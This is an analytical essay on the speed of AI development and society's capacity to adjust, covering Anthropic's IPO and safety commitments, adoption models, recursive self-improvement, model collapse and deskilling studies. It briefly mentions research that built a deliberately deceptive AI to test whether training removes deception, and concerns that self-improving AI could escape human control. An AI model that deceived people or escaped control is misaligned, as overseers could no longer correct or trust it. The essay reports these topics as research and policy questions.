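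Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", according to Quartz. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi still considers this growth disappointing and partly blames a period when the quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to its rivals'.

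New models now appear every few weeks. Google released four in autumn 2026, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Anthropic released major models on 22 September and 9 November. Its prospectus calls constant, overlapping releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, 2026). The company also tells investors that new models drive its revenue.

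Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion. In its filing, the company warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). It also warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. These warnings show that the company expects caution to have a commercial cost, but not that either problem has occurred, because companies list every risk they can think of in filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

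### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required safeguards. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this commitment could have forced the company to pause even while competitors carried on. In February 2026 Anthropic removed it from the policy.

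The race models would predict this change, because a promise to stop alone requires little sacrifice until dangerous capabilities are close and rivals are only months behind.

Anthropic had weakened a smaller promise before. It originally promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the warning signs that would trigger it, before training a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 before it had done all of this. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that rule. But the company was also cautious with this release. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that it applied the third level's stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice build a biological weapon.

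On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes one signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, as saying that the company's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast to investors in private about the same technology.

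More than 1,000 people, including several Nobel laureates, had signed within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Some of them want AI to develop faster, so the signatories agree about Anthropic's conduct but not about the danger. The organisers also say that Anthropic has pushed self-improving AI more aggressively than any other company. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic's rivals don't publish comparable data on their own research.

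### The case for staying at the front

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends going ahead on the grounds that a careful developer has more influence if it is among the leaders. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can copy. It also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in that practice. He concedes that this approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

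Anthropic has also long argued that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes how the company's researchers tried in 2023 to build a deceptive AI to find out whether standard training methods could remove the deception.

Another argument concerns China. In Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei warns that if China and the United States drew level, nothing would stop both from pushing ahead, and he proposes using part of an American lead to put safeguards in place. This fits the 2013 race model, in which a leader with a bigger advantage can take more safety precautions. But the leader in that model uses its whole advantage for safety, and a company that uses its lead to get further ahead gains no safety from it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also asks how a small advantage in AI models would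 turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's example influences its rivals. Other leading developers adopted safety policies after Anthropic published its own in 2023, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI followed it in promising to let independent evaluators work inside the company. But Anthropic has since dropped the toughest part of its 2023 policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a leading company encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still have influence, so the argument for being near the front is stronger than the argument for being first.

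### Where AI differs from an arms race

When one company matches another's AI model, both still have a product to sell and customers can benefit from lower prices, whereas countries that match each other's warheads gain little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms' profits rise if they advance equally, so they have a reason to keep going even if neither fears the other. Ending the competition might therefore slow them less than the arms-race comparison implies. The higher profits also give both firms more to lose in a disaster.

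No authority could impose rules on the two superpowers, but one American law could bind most of the leading AI developers, though not the Chinese ones. Drug companies also compete fiercely, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that regulators make them prove a medicine is safe before they can sell it, and that liability and insurance add pressure. AI companies faced few such controls at the time. American law may even hinder a joint slowdown. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that if competitors simply agreed to slow down together, a court might treat them as a cartel.

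Racing is also expensive because each more capable model costs much more than the last. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that slowing down may therefore help developers financially. If so, their support for a joint slowdown, which President Trump rejected in September, is weaker evidence that they put safety ahead of profit.

Anthropic has nonetheless given up some speed without waiting for its rivals. Amodei says that it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. It began holding the model back in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause alone, so it was more cautious than its new policy required. We would not expect that if competition alone drove its decisions. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next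 model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions).

Outsiders cannot easily check that delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. Tech Trenches is sceptical about the company's motives but accepts that something was probably postponed. The October filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Investors did not obviously object to the delay. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

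The sacrifice is small compared with the pace of the work. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. WPXI also reports that METR, a nonprofit that reviewed the company's internal data, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could lose six full weeks of work in a year and still make nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

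## How fast a society can adjust to AI

Slowing a technology by a few weeks helps only if people use the time to adjust to it. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn described a "cultural lag", the period in which a society has new tools but still follows rules and habits that suited the old ones. One of his main examples was industrial accidents. By the 1870s factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers, but an injured worker usually had to prove in court that the employer was at fault. Workers and their families bore most of the cost until around 1910, when states began to pass lasting laws requiring compensation regardless of fault.

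Lawyers use a narrower term, the "pacing problem". In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply it to AI and describe it as technical progress so rapid that laws and regulations fall behind. The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add such rules while still negotiating the rest. The Act came into force in August 2024, and most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported. The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

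Regulators can also act quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its launch, and let it return a month later once OpenAI had made changes. But it was applying an existing privacy law. Writing new rules for a technology that keeps changing takes much longer, and rules written early may fit it badly, which is the Collingridge dilemma again.

### A model of shocks

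Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, use this lag to explain how societies become overloaded. In their model, a new technology lets people do more, but people find its destructive uses before its constructive ones. This causes a shock, a period in which nobody yet knows how to handle the harm. Laws, cultural norms and treaties gradually reduce the harm and steer the technology towards better uses, a process called absorption. Gabe and Shimi argue that absorption used to succeed but now often fails, partly because new technologies arrive faster and partly because institutions have become weaker and more rigid. They conclude that if AI development continues as it has, the default result is human extinction.

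The essay doesn't measure the shocks or how fast society absorbs them, so it can't establish that society has passed its limit. Whether there is a limit at all depends on how absorption works. Suppose each technology brings 10 units of disruption. Institutions might absorb either one unit a year, however much is waiting, or 10 per cent of whatever remains each year.

**Unabsorbed disruption just after the tenth shock (invented numbers)**

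| Years between shocks | Institutions absorb one unit a year | Institutions absorb 10 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 28 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 64 | 28.6 |

If a shock comes every four years, the backlog in the first version grows by six units each time, indefinitely. In the second it levels off at about 29 units, so life is more disrupted, but the disruption stops growing. A parliament with time for only a few major bills a year resembles the first version, while thousands of schools and hospitals that each adjust on their own are closer to the second. Gabe and Shimi's warning holds only if the first kind of institution matters most.

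It is also unclear whether institutions used to be better at this. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, when doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and the United States did not ban it for ordinary cars until 1996.

### Do people find the destructive uses first?

Gabe and Shimi base this premise on the physical fact that breaking an egg or a building takes far less energy than making one. Their main historical example is nuclear technology, which destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki about a decade before it supplied civilian electricity.

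But that order probably resulted more from the Second World War than from physics. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb. Governments spent enormous sums on the bomb because they were at war. Even radioactivity had a constructive use first, since doctors had been treating cancer with radium since the early 1900s. X-rays followed the same order. Wilhelm Röntgen announced them at the end of 1895, doctors were using them to find broken bones and bullets within weeks, and reports of burns came later.

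The argument from energy shows that a building is easier to demolish than to construct, but not that people will think of an invention's destructive uses before its constructive ones. Most inventors look for paying customers, and far more people will pay for something useful than for something destructive. The argument is stronger for deliberate attacks, because a defender has to block every method and an attacker needs only one that works.

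A technology's harm can also peak late. Gabe and Shimi write that a technology's net effect is "never as negative as its initial shock", but most asbestos deaths came decades after builders adopted it. In a progress trap, the benefits come first and the damage grows, instead of shrinking after an initial shock. Their broader worry could still be right, because harms that appear late can also overwhelm a society if the technology spreads faster than people can deal with them.

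### When waiting pays

If nobody yet knows whether a technology is harmful, adopting it slowly gives society time to gather information. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how valuable that information is. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. They call it a disaster if the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to remove chatbots even if it becomes clear that students learn less.

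With the new technology equally suited to every sector, a planner who cares about society as a whole should switch a sector when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain, the output from the new technology (Q_N) minus the output from the old one (Q_O). The right side is the expected loss. There, μ is the chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracketed term is the total loss to a stuck sector, which permanently gives up the old technology's output and suffers damage of δ times the new technology's output, where δ is greater than 1. The growth rates of the old and new technologies are g_O and g_N, and ρ is the planner's discount rate.

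Each year without a disaster multiplies the odds that the technology is of the disastrous kind by e^(−λ), which lowers them by about 5 per cent when λ is 0.05. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a one-in-two chance of getting stuck, a discount rate of 4 per cent and growth of 2 per cent for the old technology. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The next table applies their formula to two speeds of improvement.

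**Best share of sectors using the new technology, if no disaster has happened**

| Years | Remaining chance of disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. After the first couple of decades, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. At a 4 per cent discount rate, a yearly income that grows by 2.6 per cent for ever is worth about 71 times its present amount, and one that grows by 3.8 per cent is worth 500 times. A year's delay therefore forgoes a much smaller share of the faster technology's total value. The damage in a sector that gets stuck also grows with the technology's capability, so its yearly loss is multiplied by 500 instead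 of 71.

Private firms would adopt the technology sooner than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, misuse does damage worth four times a sector's output, but the firm bears only half of it. By the same formula, 92 per cent of sectors would be using the slower-growing technology after 30 years, whereas the best share is 29 per cent. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform.

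Faster improvement calls for slower adoption only when the potential damage is large. When a disaster would cost a sector less than the new technology produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement calls for faster adoption. The result also depends on the discount rate. If the planner discounts at 6 per cent, the same formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the slower-improving technology and 24 for the faster one. And if every sector could switch back, the planner would have no reason to wait. The argument for caution is therefore strongest for uses that are hard to reverse, and much weaker for something like a translation tool.

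### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that this assumption matters a great deal, because if harms appear only when people use AI, society learns nothing about them by waiting.

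Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 35 per cent chance it also does damage of 4 in each, and that a full trial in the first period reveals whether it does. The first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. If people can stop when they discover harm, the second period is worth 0.65 on average, and the total is 0.25. Trying AI is then worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period. If they can't stop, the second period is worth another −0.4, and the trial is not worthwhile. Gans finds that partial adoption may then be the best way to start, because it provides some warning while committing fewer users.

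People learn about AI in both ways. Researchers can test a model for dangerous knowledge before release, but the effect of chatbots on a generation of students will appear only with use and time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two in a model where a company controls how far a technology spreads but can't reverse the spread. They find that the safest policy for a regulator who doesn't know what the company knows is to cap how much the technology can grow in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. A company with private reasons for caution can still go more slowly than the cap allows.

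A cap works well despite uncertainty about what the company knows and wants, but the regulator still has to decide where to set it. A slow legislature would struggle to keep revising the cap.

### The case that society sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think technology seldom advances much faster than society can adjust. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likens AI to electricity or the internet. A better model has no economic effect until someone builds a useful product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations change how they work. Changing organisations is usually the slowest step, and better models do little to speed it up.

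Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work, which took until the 1920s. In medicine and other risky fields, regulation and legal liability add delays. If AI follows this pattern, slow institutions will also slow its adoption, and shocks won't simply accumulate while institutions catch up.

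In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also consider it hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and surpasses people within a few years. The two accounts disagree about what drives events, so one can't simply average their dates. In more recent essays, listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability leads to sudden impacts, that AI won't replace software engineers (June 2026), and that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research (August 2026). The last claim rests on two case studies, and the leading companies have since released stronger models.

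*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026), a blogger's reply, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including manage other AIs. If so, the need to retrain people and redesign their work would no longer slow adoption, because a company could leave people out. This is a serious objection, but ability doesn't guarantee use. A hospital needs permission to let AI treat patients, however able the AI is. New companies built around AI are a stronger reason to doubt that adoption will be slow, since they have no old routines to change and could take customers from established firms without waiting for them to reorganise.

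### Adoption by the end of 2026

Few technologies have reached so many people so quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026. The models have also improved quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index, and in September it estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. For comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model released with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025.

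Use at work is much shallower. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14 per cent of workers used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents, which carry out tasks on their own. PwC ran the survey in 2025, before the latest agents, so the figures are probably higher now. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* describes a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 37 per cent of whom said that AI contributed to their organisation's operating profit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

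National figures show the same pattern. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, note that American productivity growth has stayed close to its historical average despite the surge of investment in AI. A successful transition would also be expected to look like this early on. In their model, measured productivity first falls, because firms divert workers and money from production to training and reorganisation, and rises later. Weak productivity growth is therefore evidence that adjustment takes time, but not that AI will have little effect in the end.

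*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, by a historian of technology writing as How to Think About Technology (2026), says people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". That is a fair description of most firms, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about them. Those who feared that AI would transform the whole economy within two or three years of ChatGPT's release were wrong.

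But the benefits of AI depend on wide adoption much more than some of its harms do. A company gains little from AI until it has reorganised, whereas a student who wants to avoid writing an essay needs only a phone. Teachers had to respond within weeks, even though they hadn't chosen to adopt anything. AI-aided hacking is similar, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for the bank to modernise. In these cases, slow institutions leave people less prepared for the technology without holding it back.

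### If AI speeds up its own development

The brake Narayanan and Kapoor describe also slows AI research itself less. Recursive self-improvement usually means that AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop needs AI to be useful to AI researchers, but doesn't need it to be useful to anyone else. It could run inside a few companies while most of the economy hardly changed.

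Those companies have adopted AI far faster than ordinary firms. Anthropic reports that the lines of code each of its engineers merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure directly measures research progress, since more code is not necessarily better.

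Cunningham and colleagues reason that the loop would sustain itself if each gain in capability produced enough extra research to bring about another gain of the same size. From past data, they estimate that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually makes AI algorithms more efficient by about the same percentage. A 15 per cent gain in efficiency corresponds to roughly one point on Epoch's index. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point makes researchers at least 15 per cent more productive.

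Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive by the time of the model Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 index points, that is 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold increase. At 9 per cent, each point leads to only a little more than half of another point, so progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

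Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers' estimate is probably too high, and AI helps with only some research tasks, which suggests that the true figure was below 9 per cent. But the researchers also think the figure is rising, and an average over the past two years is weak evidence about the latest models. The calculation gives some reassurance that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, but it is not much of a guide to 2027.

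An acceleration might also be uneven, because AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and these skills may not carry over to messier work. Society can also slow the loop by limiting the computing power available to it. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

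The costs of adjustment, which economists call transition costs, would probably be higher if the change happened faster. Suppose that an occupation employs 100,000 people, spread evenly over a 40-year career, so that 2,500 retire each year, and that AI halves the number of jobs. If this takes 20 years, retirements account for all the lost jobs, and nobody has to be dismissed. If it takes five years, only 12,500 people retire, and the other 37,500 have to find different work at about the same time. Cunningham and colleagues mention a real case, the China shock, which was the rapid growth of Chinese imports after about 2000. Many American factory towns still had unusually low employment more than a decade later, although the country as a whole gained from cheaper goods.

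Governments would have less time as well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it already takes years to understand what a new technology does and respond to it, and that this process may not speed up just because AI research does. Hurried officials might pass laws that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Inside AI companies, automated researchers would produce more experiments and code for people to check, while fewer people would know the work well enough to spot mistakes.

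AI tools could also help society adjust, for instance by forecasting problems or checking other AI systems' work. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how their researchers spend their time and how often AI-made errors get past human review, which would show whether reviewers are keeping up. A legislature can use AI to draft a bill in an afternoon, but it still has to hold hearings and persuade a majority, and the people affected need time to find out whether the law works.

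## AI and the human knowledge and skill it depends on

The use of AI might weaken two of its supporting conditions. One is the skill of human reviewers, who can catch an AI system's mistakes only while they know the work well themselves. The other is new human writing, which developers use to train their models. If the loss of either outweighed the gains from better models and was hard to reverse, AI would be a progress trap in the strict sense.

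### Fewer questions in public

Programmers answer each other's questions for free on the website Stack Overflow. The answers stay online for anyone who has the same problem later, and AI developers trained early language models on them. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a programmer could instead get an answer in a private chat, where other people with the same problem couldn't find it.

Activity on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after count would exaggerate ChatGPT's effect. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore compared the site with four others where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute: its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two sites for mathematics questions. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 per cent relative to those sites. The votes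 a typical post received hardly changed, which suggests that the site was not just losing bad posts. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the 2024 version of their study puts the fall at 25 per cent within six months, with the largest drops for the most popular programming languages.

Easy questions declined fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from 33.5 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 per cent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that more complex knowledge persists. But the total was shrinking, and if it fell by more than 72 per cent, the number of advanced questions fell too, despite their larger share. Across the whole site, the number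 of questions per month fell by more than 90 per cent between late 2022 and the end of 2025, so programmers were probably posting fewer hard questions as well.

This has not happened everywhere. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a decline of more than 3.4 per cent in Reddit posts asking for information in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Stack Overflow may be an extreme case, because programmers took up AI early and can test an answer by running it.

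Wikipedia has lost readers, but it is less clear whether it has lost writers. Pew Research Center reports that human page views were about 8 per cent lower in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, a fall that the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's host, attributes to chatbots and AI search summaries. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that the foundation noticed the fall only after a surge of visits from Brazil turned out to be bots posing as people. The foundation warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. That is plausible, but most readers never edit an article, so the amount of writing need not fall as much as the audience.

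### Model collapse

If people publish less while models write more, future models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can ruin a model, starting with its knowledge of rare things.

Suppose one of the 1,000 documents a model learns from mentions an obscure fact. The model then writes 1,000 new documents, and on average one of them mentions the fact. But there is a 37 per cent chance that none does (0.999 to the power of 1,000), in which case a new model trained only on these documents could not learn the fact. After five generations, the chance that the fact has vanished is about 73 per cent. If ten of the original documents had mentioned it, that chance would be only 4 per cent.

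Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits. When they kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) explains why keeping the human data helps. In the simplest case it analyzes, if each generation's output replaces the old data, every generation adds one unit of error, so ten generations add ten units. If developers instead add the output to all the earlier data, the total error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which comes to 1.55 units after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. But under the theory in *Strong Model Collapse* (Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), even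 one part of synthetic data in a thousand can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Developers have good reason to keep their human data, and they can check or filter what models write before reusing it, so they can avoid the severe form of model collapse. But human writing from before 2023 contains nothing about the software, diseases and laws that came later, so developers still need new knowledge.

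### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, ask what happens to the supply of new knowledge when AI gives people good advice. In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, as a programmer does by posting the solution to a rare bug. They get almost none of the benefit of this contribution, so they ignore it when deciding how much to learn.

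AI in this model gives advice about each person's own case, so people put less effort into learning, and as a by-product they add less to general knowledge. The world also keeps changing, which makes old knowledge less accurate. If X is the accuracy of general knowledge in one period, its accuracy in the next is

X′ = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)],

where e is each person's learning effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much a unit of effort contributes, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Effort falls as AI becomes more accurate and rises with general knowledge, because knowing one's own case is of little use to someone who lacks the general facts.

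The next table applies Acemoglu and colleagues' formulas to a simple case in which a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both. An AI accuracy of 1 means the AI's information is as accurate as what people know about their own case before they learn anything.

**Long-run results (illustrative settings)**

| AI accuracy | Learning effort (no AI = 100) | Right about general facts | Right about own case | Right about both |
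|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67% | 71% | 48% |
| 2 | 22 | 63% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 | 6 | 55% | 97% | 54% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 35% | 99.7% | 35% |

In the model, moderately accurate AI improves decisions, but very accurate AI eventually makes them worse than they were without it. Each person has good reason to use the AI because it gives them better advice than they had before. Later users bear the loss because they inherit less general knowledge. This is a progress trap in the strict sense. The model also multiplies the two kinds of knowledge, much as the benefit formula multiplies capability by supporting condition.

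In these settings general knowledge declines but does not disappear, and less accurate AI would restore it. Recovery becomes harder if people respond very strongly to the rewards for learning. Suppose little general knowledge is left and half of it is lost. A quarter of the previous effort is then enough to maintain what remains, while the reward for learning falls by about 29 per cent. If a 1 per cent lower reward reduces effort by 4 per cent, effort also falls to about a quarter, which is just enough. If people respond more strongly than that, effort falls too far and knowledge shrinks further, which lowers the reward again. Above a certain level of AI accuracy, general knowledge then vanishes however much there was at the start.

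A response of 4 per cent would be unusually strong. By most estimates, working hours change by less than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent change in pay, although nobody has measured the equivalent response for learning. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model, adds that mandatory training would prevent a complete collapse in professions such as medicine. The gradual decline that the theory describes is therefore more likely than the self-feeding collapse.

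In the model, better pooling of human knowledge always helps, because more people benefit from each discovery and have more reason to learn. AI may improve pooling, but not automatically. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that an AI system that gathers what people believe can worsen learning if it updates too quickly. In the paper's model, several systems trained on particular topics are more reliable than a single global one.

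If knowledge has already fallen too low to recover on its own, Acemoglu and colleagues' remedy is a temporary ban on such AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls this politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a government requiring medical software to give worse advice. The paper also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates some knowledge of its own, and find that general knowledge then settles above zero but still declines unless the AI's contribution is large. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations, so no older people are around to pass on what they know. Their presence would slow a decline, but it would not help once the older generation had also learnt less.

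### What happens to people's skills

The most worrying evidence of lost skill comes from experienced doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations unaided. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

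Every one of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they had lost so much skill in three months. Other things had changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with the software running, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. They may have become less attentive in general, or they may have been busier and seeing different patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found.

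A Norwegian trial tested what happens after doctors stop using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after its use. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before and 30.0 per cent after. The less experienced doctors had 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which may have hidden some loss of skill, and the trial could have missed a modest decline among the experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but temporary. If so, doctors have reason to be careful on days when the software is off, but the effect is not a progress trap.

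Students have more to lose because they have not yet acquired the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Some had no AI, some could ask GPT-4 anything, and some used a tutor built on the same model that gave hints instead of solutions. Fan (2026) reports the results in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. Those with the tutor did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same in the exam.

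The tutor therefore prevented the harm but did not detectably improve learning, even though practice scores more than doubled. Bastani and colleagues had also given it correct answers and advice from teachers, so the hints may not be the only reason it prevented the harm.

Outside experiments, students mostly use AI as they like. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million sessions on ALEKS, an online mathematics course. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require work on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems, while fifth-graders' times hardly changed.

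The study also covered a college placement test that some students take under supervision. Among supervised students, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, while among unsupervised students they rose by 85 per cent. If 70 per cent of supervised students would otherwise have been right, a 25 per cent fall in the odds leaves about 64 per cent. The 25 per cent estimate is based on fewer than 7,000 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. But the opposite results for the two groups are hard to explain unless students were using AI.

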